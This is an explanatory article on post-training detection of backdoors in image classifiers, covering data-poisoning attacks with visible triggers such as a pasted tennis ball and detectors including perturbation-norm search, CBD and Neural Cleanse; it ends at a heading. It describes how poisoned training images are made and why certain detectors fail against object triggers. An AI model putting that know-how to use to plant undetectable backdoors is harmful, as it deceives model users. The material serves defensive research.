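# Detecting Backdoors with Visible Object Triggers in Image Classifiers

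## Backdoors, triggers and the defender's position

A backdoor in an image classifier is a learned rule that makes the classifier output an attacker's chosen label whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is in the picture, and behave normally otherwise. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks. Training on thousands of labelled pictures sets their internal numbers, the weights, so anyone who can add pictures to the training set can influence what the network learns, which is called data poisoning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was among the first papers to use data poisoning to create a backdoor. Its road-sign classifier labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them.

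The attacker needs only a way to contribute data, not knowledge of the network's design, and large training sets tend to come from many contributors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme on finding backdoors (which it calls "trojans") in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's results.

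### An attack with a tennis ball

Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) give a small example of the attack in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*. They used photographs of six breeds from a public collection of cat and dog pictures. To make each poisoned picture, they pasted a tennis ball into a clean photograph of a chihuahua and labelled the result "Abyssinian", a breed of cat. They generated many candidates with the ball in random places and picked by hand the ones in which it looked natural. The team added 50 of these pictures to 900 clean ones and trained a network on the mixture, with the same settings they had used for a network trained without the poisoned pictures.

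Training adjusts the weights to reproduce the labels. The ball distinguishes those fifty pictures from every other chihuahua picture, so the network learns to classify a chihuahua with a ball as an Abyssinian. The attacker wants images of the source class, chihuahua, to be classified as the target class, Abyssinian. An ordered combination of source and target is a class pair. A classifier with K classes has K(K−1) class pairs, or 30 for the six breeds. An attacker may also choose several source classes, up to all K−1 classes other than the target.

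Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the classifier gets right. It was 88.7% for the clean twin and 90.0% for the poisoned network, a difference of about four images in a test set of 300, in the attacker's favour. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class. With the ball placed at random in the test images, it was 84.0%, the lowest among the team's nine object-trigger attacks.

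A user who measures only clean accuracy learns nothing about the ball, because the test pictures do not contain it. Gu and colleagues describe a user who accepts the network if its accuracy on held-back images reaches an agreed level, and an attacker who aims to meet that level. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they tried all 90 class pairs with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Clean error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell, while the attack failed on at most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger.

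Label flipping, in which an attacker gives random training images wrong labels, can be easier to notice than a backdoor. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two attacks on three simple classifiers, none of them a deep network. With a fifth of the digit labels flipped, logistic regression lost 7 points of clean accuracy. With a backdoor, no classifier lost more than 1.15 points on the digits, and across both data sets the classifiers assigned 96.7% to 100% of the images with the trigger to the target class. However, one of the three classifiers, a random forest, also lost little accuracy with flipped labels.

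A backdoor can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In one of the road-sign attacks by Gu and colleagues, which used a picture of a bomb as the sticker, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. But a user would need a clean version of the model to recognise these drops, and could then use that version instead.

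### Two ways to put a trigger into a picture

To a classifier, a picture is a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. Take them as scaled to run from 0 to 1. One way to embed a trigger is to add it:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}(x + u), \qquad \lVert u \rVert_p < \epsilon$$

The formula adds the pattern u to the clean picture x value by value, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The condition on the right requires the size of u, measured by some norm, to be below a bound ε. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the changes. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so one large change counts for more than many tiny ones with the same total. The attacker adds the same u, in the same position, to every picture.

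The tennis ball needs a different formula, one that replaces pixels:

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + v \odot m, \qquad m_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here v is the picture of the ball and m is the mask, a map with a 1 at every pixel the ball covers and a 0 everywhere else. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The ball replaces the clean picture where the mask is 1, and the picture stays unchanged where the mask is 0. The mask can differ from picture to picture, and it must for the ball to look believable, because the grass is not always in the same corner.

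For any single picture, replacing pixels with the ball is equivalent to adding u = (v − x) ⊙ m. This u depends on the pixels the ball covers, and it can be large, since a bright ball over dark fur changes each covered value by a large part of the whole range. If a method assumes that u is small and the same for every picture, both assumptions are false here.

What a person sees depends on the values in the mask as well as on the formula. Xiang and colleagues mention a variant of the replacement formula in which the mask value is very small instead of 1, so the trigger becomes a faint watermark and most of the clean picture shows through.

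### What counts as a visible object trigger

A visible object trigger is a visible pattern that replaces a bounded region of the image and that a person would take for an ordinary part of the scene. An imperceptible trigger is a pixel change too small or too sparse for a person to notice. Research papers usually call object triggers "perceptible", but that term names only one of the properties that matter. Visibility, a large norm and plausibility in the scene often occur together, but not always.

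Two triggers in a companion paper on imperceptible triggers, *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, differ in norm and visibility. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) used them to poison classifiers of colour photographs 32 pixels square. One trigger was a chessboard pattern over the entire image, which brightened every second pixel by about 0.005, a little over one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Its L2 norm was 0.2, and even careful inspection does not reveal it. The other trigger altered one colour value in each of four pixels. Its L2 norm was 0.6, and a person who scrutinises the image can find it.

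The ranking so far matches what a person sees, but the L1 norm reverses it because the chessboard's 1,536 tiny changes add up to about 7.8, while the four larger changes add up to about 1.2. A norm only approximates human perception, and the ranking can depend on which norm is used. Both triggers worked, with average attack success rates above 97%, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

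The faint pattern over the whole image is therefore an imperceptible trigger, although it touches every part of the picture. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues put on handwritten digits also counts as imperceptible, because it is too sparse for someone leafing through the data to notice and nobody would call it an object in the scene. Its classification is less clear, though, because it sits in a corner that is always dark in the clean images, so anyone who knows where to look will see it. If it goes from full black to full white, its L2 norm is also 1, five times that of the chessboard.

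A patch of coloured noise in a corner fails the definition for the opposite reason. It is visible, replaces a region and has a large norm, but no real scene contains it. Xiang and colleagues criticise the noise-like patch used to test Neural Cleanse, an earlier detector, on these grounds, along with the Firefox icon used in another set of tests. Khan and Abusager's white square has the same problem.

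A detector that examines only the network does not use poisoned images, so an unnatural-looking patch does not make its task easier. Xiang and colleagues accept such patches for measuring a detector's quality, but they object to always placing the patch in the same corner, because the network then learns the location along with the pattern. Results on corner patches are therefore evidence about visible triggers, but weaker evidence about object triggers such as tennis balls.

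A sticker on a stop sign meets the definition if such a sticker might be found there. Gu and colleagues used stickers of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With each sticker, the classifier mistook more than 90% of the stickered stop signs for speed-limit signs. The yellow square would go unnoticed on most streets, but the bomb might attract attention.

Reese and colleagues describe two further cases. Some TrojAI triggers were colour filters, such as a sepia tone over the whole photograph. A person can see the tone but may find nothing odd about it, so the trigger is not imperceptible. It is not a visible object trigger either, because it has no object or bounded region. The second case is a "semantic" backdoor, for which the attacker picks training photographs that already contain, say, a red car, and changes only their labels. The attacker edits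 no pixels, so the norm of the change is zero, but the trigger is a plain visible object. It meets the definition because the car replaces part of the background in the photograph by hiding whatever stood behind it.

Unlike the other two properties, plausibility depends on the image as well as the trigger. A bird is plausible in the sky above an aeroplane but implausible in an underwater scene, and a tennis ball suits photographs of dogs. The attacker therefore has to match the object to the source class, and in many domains will struggle to find an object that suits every class. This gives some reason to expect few source classes when the trigger is a well-disguised object, but it is not a guarantee, since an attacker may care little about disguise.

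The disguise is also limited because it doesn't hide the wrong label. An inspector who compared the picture of the chihuahua with the label "Abyssinian" would catch the error however natural the ball looked. An everyday object can also give the attack away by accident. Xiang and colleagues point out in the companion paper that if spectacles are the trigger for a face-recognition system, somebody might put on a pair and notice that the system's answer changes.

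### The defender after training

Whoever trains the network can defend it by searching the data for poisoned pictures before or during training. Defenders often train a first network on the suspect data and examine its internal responses, because poisoned and clean pictures with the same label may form separate groups there. They then remove the suspicious group and train again.

A defender can also inspect each picture as it arrives at the deployed classifier. In 2020, Xiang and colleagues knew of no published backdoor defence of this kind, but Reese and colleagues list one, STRIP. It superimposes other images on the incoming picture and checks whether the output stays unusually steady, on the assumption that a trigger overrides everything else in view. Simple filters are not enough. When Xiang and colleagues blurred the pet photographs slightly, the label changed for 4% of the pictures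 with the tennis ball and 12% of the clean ones, so an alarm based on changed labels would mostly have flagged clean pictures.

Post-training detection falls between these two moments and inspects the finished classifier before anyone relies on it. It suits defenders who install an app, buy a model from a supplier or inherit an old system whose training data no longer exists. TrojAI concentrated on it because many organisations use models whose training they cannot oversee.

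The post-training defender has the network itself, including its structure and weights, and so can do more than test it on images. The defender can use the weights to compute how changing any pixel would affect the score of any class, and then use optimisation to search for a pattern that would act as a trigger. This is called trigger inversion, and Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

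The defender also holds a clean set, a small collection of correctly labelled pictures without triggers. For the pet classifier, Xiang and colleagues used 30 pictures per class. The defender does not have the training data, and so has no sample of the trigger.

In the usual description of this position, the defender also cannot retrain the network. Xiang and colleagues grant that retraining on clean data would remove the backdoor, but they assume that the defender has too few clean images or too little computing power to do it. This assumption is more convincing for the small colour photographs, where the clean set has 1,000 pictures and the training set 50,000, than for the pets, where the clean set has 180 and the training set 900. For the pets, the experimenters also started from a network that someone else had already trained on other pictures, which makes retraining easier still.

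Researchers also disagree on whether the defender may study other classifiers known to be clean or poisoned. TrojAI supplied its teams with collections of such classifiers. Xiang and colleagues call access to them unrealistic in practice and do not use them.

The defender wants to know whether the network has a backdoor and, if so, which classes it involves. Someone who has no replacement for the pet classifier but knows that the target class is "Abyssinian" can distrust that answer and still use the other five. A pattern that reliably changes the output is not enough to prove poisoning, because Reese and colleagues found that networks can also learn exploitable shortcuts from unpoisoned data, for instance by associating cows with grassy backgrounds.

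A defender looking for a visible object trigger, such as a tennis ball, faces three problems. First, methods for detecting imperceptible triggers, such as a faint chessboard pattern, may not transfer. They look for a change with an abnormally small norm that still causes a whole class to be misclassified, and adding a ball is not a small change, so it is unclear what they could find. Second, checking every class pair can take a lot of computation, with 30 searches for six classes, 9,900 for a hundred and 999,000 for a thousand. Xiang and colleagues left a more efficient version for thousands of classes to future work. Third, the defender doesn't know how many source classes the attacker used. There may be as few as one or as many as all K−1, and the trigger may also cause misclassification in classes the attacker never chose.

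## Perturbation size as the sign of a backdoor

Anyone who knows a classifier's weights can compute a faint pattern that usually changes the classifier's output when added to one particular picture. A single pattern that does this for every picture of a class is much harder to find, and in a clean network it normally has to be large. In a backdoored network, the trigger already works on every picture of the class, and if it is imperceptible, it is also small.

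Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) turned this observation into a detector in *Revealing Backdoors, Post-Training, in DNN Classifiers via Novel Inference on Optimized Perturbations*. For each pair of classes, the defender searches for a small pattern that makes the network classify most images from the source class as the target class. If one pair needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, the defender concludes that the network has a backdoor. Their companion paper on imperceptible triggers gives a longer, revised version of this work.

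### Searching one class pair

Call the source class s, the target class t, the defender's clean pictures of the source class D_s, and the shared pattern v. Ideally the defender would solve this problem:

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\mathrm{clip}(x+v)) = t\big] \ \ge\ \pi$$

The sum counts the source pictures that the classifier f assigns to t after the defender has added v to them. Their share must reach π, for example 0.8. But a count is a poor guide for a search, because it jumps when a picture changes class and stays flat in between. Xiang and colleagues therefore use the network's average probability for class t, which changes smoothly:

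$$J_{st}(v) = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} p\big(t \mid \mathrm{clip}(x+v)\big)$$

The search then goes as follows.

1. Set v to zero and count the share of source pictures that the network already assigns to t.
2. If the share is below π, use the weights to compute how J changes with each value in v, and move v a small step in the direction that lowers J.
3. Add the new v to every source picture, clip the results and count again.
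4. Repeat until the share reaches π, then stop and record the norm of v.

These steps don't penalise a large v. The pattern stays small only because it starts at zero and the search stops at the first success. An explicit penalty might give a smaller pattern, but the defender would have to choose how heavily to weigh size against misclassification. Xiang and colleagues avoid that choice and accept a v that may not be the smallest possible, since they only need the attacked pair's pattern to be much smaller than the others. If the step size is too large, the search overshoots and gives a norm well above what misclassification requires.

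The other settings matter less. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, usually with cars as the source class and trucks as the target. For the four-pixel triggers, Xiang and colleagues varied π from 0.4 to 0.9, and the detector always got at least 80% of the attacked classifiers right. They normally gave it 100 clean pictures per class, but it got more than 80% right with only ten, and the gains levelled off above 25. By that standard, the 30 pictures per class for the pet classifier would be enough.

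### Turning ninety norms into one alarm

Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, so the defender gets 90 norms and must decide whether the smallest is abnormal. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each norm, r = 1/‖v‖, so that suspicious pairs stand out at the upper end instead of crowding together near zero. For example, a norm of 1.25 becomes 0.8, while a norm of 0.1 becomes 10.

They then need a null distribution, the spread of reciprocals that a network without a backdoor would produce. They use a Gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with a long right tail, and estimate its parameters from the network under inspection. Some of the 90 values may come from the backdoor, so they set aside the K−1 largest reciprocals and fit the curve to the remaining (K−1)². They set aside K−1 because they assume at most one target class, which means at most K−1 pairs can belong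 to an attack. For ten classes, they set aside nine values and use 81.

If the defender simply fitted a Gamma curve to those 81 values, the fit would be wrong for a clean network. In a clean network the nine missing values belong to the same distribution as the others, and leaving them out would make the tail look shorter than it is. Xiang and colleagues therefore fit the conditional density

$$g(r \mid r < r_{\min}) = \frac{g(r)}{G(r_{\min})}, \qquad r < r_{\min}$$

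where r_min is the smallest of the nine values set aside, g is the Gamma density and G(r) is the probability that a value from it is at most r. The fit takes into account that every value it uses had to lie below r_min, and makes no claim that the region above is empty. The parameters it yields also determine the full curve, tail included.

The defender can now ask how surprising the largest reciprocal, r_max, would be if there were no backdoor:

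$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

G(r_max) is the chance that one clean pair is at or below r_max. If the pairs are independent, raising G(r_max) to the power K(K−1) gives the chance that all K(K−1) pairs are. The p-value is the chance that at least one clean pair exceeds r_max, and the defender raises an alarm if p is below 0.05.

Suppose K is 10 and G(r_max) is 0.999, so that only one clean pair in a thousand would give so large a reciprocal. Then 0.999 to the power 90 is about 0.914, and p is about 0.086. The defender raises no alarm, because a one-in-a-thousand value is not very surprising among 90 pairs. If G(r_max) is 0.9999, p is about 0.009 and the defender raises the alarm. The threshold for G(r_max) is about 0.9994, which corresponds to one clean pair in 1,750.

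That is far out in the tail for a curve fitted to 81 values, all of them below r_min, so the test depends heavily on the Gamma curve having the right shape there. The 90 values may not be independent either, since many pairs share a class. In the experiments, these simplifications made the detector conservative. None of 25 clean classifiers set it off at a threshold of 0.05 or 0.2, though a perfectly calibrated test would have given about five false alarms at 0.2. Their average p-value was 0.59, compared with the 0.5 expected from a calibrated test.

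Detection depended heavily on leaving the largest values out of the curve fit. With the standard version, 92% to 100% of the classifiers in three attacked groups gave an alarm with a correct class pair. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the curve to all 90 reciprocals, the figures fell to between 44% and 52%, because the backdoor's large values stretched the curve's tail and no longer stood out.

The conference version handles this problem by taking each class in turn as the suspected target. It sets aside the K−1 reciprocals with that target, fits a curve to the rest and computes a p-value for the largest one it set aside. The overall p-value is 1 − (1 − p_min)^K, where p_min is the smallest of the K p-values. This version raised false alarms on two of 25 clean classifiers. In single trials on four data sets with between 10 and 100 classes, the clean classifier's p-value was between 0.24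 and 0.88, and the attacked classifier's was never above 3 × 10⁻⁹. The gap is large, but one classifier of each kind per data set is too few to estimate an error rate.

After an alarm, the defender picks the pair with the largest reciprocal and uses its v as an estimate of the trigger. For a chessboard attack, the estimate was visibly a chessboard. For one of the four-pixel attacks, the search mostly changed the region around one of the four pixels and left the other three largely unchanged. The search finds a pattern that causes the misclassification, but it may not be the attacker's pattern. Even without a backdoor, a small pattern may be enough to make the classifier confuse two classes that look alike, and the paper proposes a correction for some such cases.

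### Why an object might escape

Xiang and colleagues argue in their paper on object triggers that this detector "cannot be borrowed for detecting perceptible backdoors". Some of their reasons are stronger than others.

One is that an object is not a small change. Suppose a patch of 7 by 7 pixels covers part of a CIFAR-10 picture, and each colour value in it differs by 0.5 from the value it replaces. The patch has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 values, so the L2 norm of the change is

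$$\sqrt{147 \times 0.5^2} \approx 6.1$$

In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the average norm for unattacked class pairs was 1.24. The patch's norm is therefore about five times that of the pattern that moves images from one class to another when there is no backdoor. It would fall to 1.24 only if the patch differed from what it covers by about 0.1 per value. At a difference of 0.5, a patch of just two pixels would have a norm of about 1.24. A tennis ball in a photograph 128 pixels square would have an even larger norm, although the norms for clean pairs in such a network could also be different.

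The attacker also replaces pixels, while the search adds to them. To describe a ball fully, the defender needs both its picture and a mask marking where it goes. A single added v can rarely replace both, because the change a ball makes differs from picture to picture. Addition reliably removes the background only when it pushes values all the way to 0 or 1, where clipping holds them. On a 7 by 7 patch, changing each value by a full unit to do this would give v a norm of about 12.

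Another method from the same research group relies even more on addition, but is meant for a defender who has the training data. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) repeat the search over class pairs, but look for a v that moves source pictures to the target class when added and returns the poisoned pictures to their original class when subtracted. This makes sense for a faint chessboard, since adding a pattern and then subtracting it leaves nearly the same picture. Subtraction cannot recover the part of the dog behind the ball, because the attacker deleted those pixels. This is a problem for cleaning the training data, but a post-training defender does not have to restore any picture to detect a backdoor.

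The defender also has to choose where to start the search. Zero is a natural starting point when looking for a small addition, but there is no equally natural first guess for the shape, position and colours of an unknown object. If the defender searches for the picture and the mask together from a bad guess, Xiang and colleagues expect the result to be a pattern that is unrelated to the trigger and covers an implausibly large part of the image.

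Finally, they argue that finding the right object would not help, because its norm and the norms for clean pairs would all be large, and the defender would have no measure to tell them apart. In the example above, the reciprocal is about 0.16 for the patch and about 0.8 for an average clean pair. The test flags only unusually large reciprocals, so it would miss the attacked pair.

But the search would probably never report a norm of 6.1, because it stops at the first pattern that moves enough pictures. An attacked network can still confuse chihuahuas with Abyssinians in the ordinary ways. If an ordinary pattern of norm 1.24 moves enough pictures, the search stops before it reaches the much larger ball. The attacked pair would then have a normal norm and raise no alarm. The trigger's size is therefore not enough to support the argument, which needs the stronger claim that no small addition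 sets off the backdoor.

### A large trigger with a small working version

That claim is false for at least one kind of trigger. In their companion paper, Xiang and colleagues trained 25 more CIFAR-10 classifiers with a chessboard trigger of norm 1.2 instead of 0.2. This norm is much larger than the attack needs, and a careful observer can see the trigger. It also nearly equals the average norm of 1.24 for the unattacked pairs in these classifiers. If detection depended on the trigger being smaller than ordinary patterns, it should have failed.

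It succeeded on all 25. The search again found chessboards, but their average norm was 0.101 (standard deviation 0.017), about a twelfth of the norm of the trigger in the poisoned pictures. The network therefore responded to a much fainter chessboard than the one it had learned from. The average change to a colour value was less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The detector therefore measures the smallest addition that sets off the backdoor, or at least the smallest that the search can find. The trigger's own norm is only an upper limit on the size of that addition, and only for a trigger that adds the same pattern to every picture. A large norm alone does not prove that an object will escape detection. Xiang and colleagues repeat in their conclusion that a tennis ball or a pair of glasses violates their basic assumption, because its norm may be much larger than the average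 for clean pairs. But their own experiment had already shown that the detector can succeed when that assumption does not hold.

How much this helps with objects depends on whether a faint object also triggers the backdoor. If the 7 by 7 patch could be weakened as much as the chessboard, its norm would drop from 6.1 to about 0.5, well below the 1.24 of an ordinary pair. If it could be weakened only fivefold, its norm would be about the same as an ordinary pair's. A weakened ball is transparent, with the dog's fur showing through it, and a network trained only on solid balls may or may not respond to it. The chessboard experiment cannot settle this, because the chessboard is laid over a complete picture at any strength.

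The training examples also differed. Each chessboard picture contained the same addition in the same place, so the network could learn to connect that exact addition with the target class. A pasted ball adds no constant pattern, so the network must learn what a ball looks like, and the training data contain no single v for the search to recover. The detector caught 23 of 25 four-pixel triggers with the L2 norm and all 25 with the L1 norm, which suggests that a constant addition matters more here than covering the whole picture.

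### Searching inside the network

The companion paper also has a direct test of replaced pixels. A deep network works in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The first layer of these networks is convolutional, which means that it slides small filters over the picture and records how strongly each spot matches, say, an edge or a colour. Xiang and colleagues split the network after this layer. They call the first part f₁ and search for a pattern v to add to its output instead of to the pixels:

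$$J^{G}_{st}(v) = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} p_G\big(t \mid f_1(x) + v\big)$$

Here p_G is the probability that the rest of the network assigns to class t. The defender starts at zero, stops at π, and tests the reciprocals as before.

The change made little difference on the faint triggers. Detection fell from 92% to 88% for the four-pixel attacks and rose from 92% to 100% for chessboards with one source class, and there were no false alarms on the 25 clean classifiers. Another test used a trigger that multiplies pixel values. It brightened every second pixel by 2%, so the size of the perturbation depended on the image. Both versions of the search detected this attack, the internal version with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹³.

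For a trigger that replaces a patch of pixels, the original search failed and the internal one succeeded. This is the most relevant result for visible triggers, but the paper covers it in two sentences and leaves the experiments to a supplement. The main text does not give the patch size or the number of classifiers, or explain why only the internal search succeeded. One possibility is that the first layer usually outputs more numbers than the picture contains, so adding a pattern to its output can have effects that no change of pixels could. The internal search may then find a small pattern that activates the backdoor but that no picture could produce.

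The failure of the original version supports the paper's conclusion about objects, but for a different reason from the one given in the paper. For these patches, a search for small additions to the pixels did not find an abnormally small one. Either the network did not respond to a faint patch, or it did and the search missed the right pattern. A better search would help only in the second case.

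The internal version works, which contradicts the stronger claim that the whole approach is useless once the attacker replaces pixels. A small norm can still reveal the backdoor if the defender measures it in the right place. But a tennis ball is very different from a replaced patch. Xiang and colleagues' formula for these attacks uses a single mask for all pictures, so the patch always appears in the same place. Varying the ball's position could make detection easier, because a network that accepts the ball anywhere can be triggered in more ways, or harder, because the network cannot rely on a few fixed positions in the first layer. The main text describes no experiment with an object in varying positions.

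The original search is therefore a weak test for a tennis ball trigger in the pet classifier, and finding nothing is little evidence that the backdoor is absent. The internal search is worth running as well. It can show the defender which classes are suspicious, but the v it finds is a pattern of filter responses, so the defender cannot view it as a picture of the trigger.

### A detector with a guarantee

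So far the evidence consists of individual attacks that a detector caught or missed. In *CBD* (2023), Xiang, Xiong and Li presented what they describe as the first certified backdoor detector, meaning that they prove a condition under which it must catch an attack. The proof applies whether the attacker adds a pattern or pastes an object, so in principle the guarantee covers a tennis ball. The condition depends directly on the size of the change to the picture.

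The detector tests for a backdoor without searching for the trigger. It takes one correctly classified picture from each of the K classes, makes 1,024 copies of each picture with random Gaussian noise, and records how often the network assigns the copies to each class. It then averages these frequencies over the K pictures, and the largest average is called the local dominant probability. If noise never changed a label, every class would average 1/K, or 0.1 for ten classes, which is the lowest possible local dominant probability. In a network with a backdoor, triggered pictures lie close to clean ones when the trigger is small, and the network assigns the region around the triggered pictures to the target class. Noise pushes some of the clean pictures into that region. With four classes, if 40% of the noisy copies from the three other classes are assigned to the target class and all of its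 own copies stay there, its average is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55, far above the minimum of 0.25.

The defender sets the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which compares a new value with a set of known cases without assuming a particular distribution. The known cases are "shadow models", clean classifiers with the same architecture as the inspected network, which the defender trains on the clean set. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 0.05, the defender flags the network if its local dominant probability is higher than those of at least 95 of them. Shadow models trained on few images sometimes have very high values even though they are clean, so the defender may treat the m largest values as outliers. With m = 20, the network's value has to exceed those of only 76 of the 100 shadow models to raise an alarm.

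Discarding some of the shadow models makes the detector more sensitive but weakens its protection against false alarms. As the number of shadow models grows, the limit on the false-alarm rate approaches 5% if the defender discards none and 24% if the defender discards a fifth of them. In tests with a fifth discarded, the observed false-alarm rate was zero on road signs and house numbers and 25% on CIFAR-10.

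Using shadow models also requires more from the defender than searching for a small pattern. In the main experiments on the three smaller data sets, the defender had 5,000 clean pictures, while the companion paper's search used 1,000. Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender has no good clean classifier, since otherwise the defender would just use it, but poor ones are enough for comparison. Ten shadow models gave nearly the same detection rates as a hundred in most tests.

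The guarantee comes from the overlap between two clouds of noise. Suppose that at least a share π of the noisy copies of every triggered picture go to the target class, even the worst of them. (This π measures how well the trigger survives noise and has nothing to do with the stopping share in the earlier search.) Let Δ be the largest L2 norm of the change that the trigger makes to any of the pictures, and σ the strength of the noise. The cloud around a clean picture overlaps with the cloud around its triggered version, so some of the clean picture's noisy copies must go to the target class as well. The proof gives a minimum for their share:

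$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\pi) + \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is at most z. If this minimum is above the alarm threshold τ that the shadow models set, the detector must give an alarm. Solving for Δ gives the condition in the form that the authors state it:

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\tau) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right)$$

A small trigger meets this condition if it survives noise well, but a large one meets it only if it survives noise almost perfectly. For CIFAR-10, the paper's procedure set σ to 1.14. With a very robust trigger (π = 0.99) whose norm is 0.75, at least 95% of the noisy clean copies must go to the target class. At a norm of 1.5, the minimum is 84%. For the 7 by 7 patch, whose norm is 6.1, the minimum is about 0.14%, while the alarm threshold for ten classes can never be below 10%. Even at a 10% threshold, the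 guarantee would cover the patch only if fewer than about one in 36,000 noisy triggered copies were assigned to another class.

*CBD* (2023) tests the guarantee on random added patterns, with 50 attacks for each combination of data set and range of norms. The data sets are GTSRB (German road signs), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The paper reports the best figures across its choices of noise and outliers.

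| Data set | Norm up to 0.75: detected | Norm up to 0.75: guaranteed | Norm 0.75 to 1.5: detected | Norm 0.75 to 1.5: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% | 98% | 100% | 68% |
| SVHN | 100% | 84% | 100% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 84% | 28% |

Across the settings tested, larger triggers lowered both detection and the guarantee's coverage, especially on GTSRB and SVHN. The best detection rates (shown in the table) stayed high, but the best coverage fell on three of the four data sets and rose slightly on CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that a stronger trigger can be easier for the network to learn and therefore more resistant to noise, which partly offsets the effect of its size.

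They also tested patches of noise, two pixels square on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 and three pixels square on SVHN. With a fifth of the shadow models discarded, the detector found 90% of the attacks on GTSRB, 95% on SVHN and 75% on CIFAR-10, but guaranteed detection of only 15%, 65% and 25%, respectively. For chessboards, it guaranteed detection of at least 85% on every data set. They attribute the low figures for patches to their larger norms. Even a patch two pixels square has a norm of about 1.7 if each value changes by 0.5, which is consistent with this explanation.

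An attack outside the guarantee may still be detected, as most of the patches were. But these patches covered four or nine pixels, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well the method would detect a ball that covers hundreds. The authors name triggers with larger norms, including "subject-based" ones, as a goal for future work. They add in an appendix that simpler detectors or human inspection may easily reveal very large triggers, but the post-training defender has no pictures with the trigger for a person to inspect.

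## Mask size as the sign of a backdoor

Adding a visible object to an image changes it by a large norm, so a defender can instead measure the trigger's size by counting the pixels it replaces. By this measure, a ball that covers 2% of the image is a small trigger, whatever its colour.

Wang, Yao and colleagues built a detector on this count in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign pictures from all the other classes to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the defender concludes that it is the target of a backdoor. Ten classes take ten searches instead of one for each of the 90 source-target pairs, because the method assumes that the attacker used all the other classes as sources.

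### Searching for a picture and a mask together

The search uses the formula for replacing pixels, but both the picture v and the mask m are unknown. For a suspected target class t and a set X of clean pictures, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\,v}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t,\ f(x \odot (1-m) + v \odot m)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network f gives to class t. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The last term is the sum of the mask's values, multiplied by a weight λ.

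A small mask sum doesn't always mean a small patch. An attacker's mask contains only zeros and ones, but the defender's mask can also take values in between, so that the optimisation can change it in small steps. If the final mask is solid, its sum is the number of pixels it covers, so a solid patch of 20 pixels has a sum of 20. A faint mask with the value 0.02 at all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture has about the same sum.

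When t is the true target, the attacker's trigger is one solution, so the best mask should be no larger than the trigger. A clean class normally needs a larger mask, because the pattern has to outweigh the features of every other class at once. Wang and colleagues searched using the training pictures, which a post-training defender does not have, but they report similar results with test pictures.

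### The price of a pixel

The weight λ sets the penalty for each additional pixel the mask covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search can end with one of three masks. An empty mask leaves the loss at 8. A 20-pixel mask that reproduces the trigger lowers it to 0.01, and a 300-pixel mask that covers much of the picture lowers it to 0.001.

With λ at 0.1, the total is 8 for the empty mask, 2.01 for the 20-pixel trigger mask and 30.001 for the sprawling mask, so the trigger mask's total is lowest. With λ at 0.5, the trigger mask's total rises to 10.01, so the empty mask's is lowest and the pictures keep their original labels. With λ at 0.00001, the sprawling mask has the lowest total, 0.004, compared with 0.0102 for the trigger mask.

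Any λ between about 0.00003 and 0.4 would give the right answer in this example. The workable range can be much narrower in a real search, because the search starts from a guess and may settle on a solution that is better only than its immediate neighbours. Unless Xiang and colleagues chose λ carefully on CIFAR-10, they got either a small mask that caused too few misclassifications or a pattern spread over much of the picture and unrelated to the real trigger.

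The comparison with Neural Cleanse used a separate λ for each attack, 0.1 for four of the five CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.6 for the fifth, which was on a different network design. Each value was chosen to produce a small mask that caused many misclassifications to the true target class. A defender does not know that class, so the tuning favoured Neural Cleanse.

Wang and colleagues avoid this choice by adjusting λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still move to t. They found that detection did not depend much on that percentage. Xiang and colleagues give a single λ for each attack and do not mention adjusting it automatically, which may explain part of their trouble.

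### An anomaly index for ten classes

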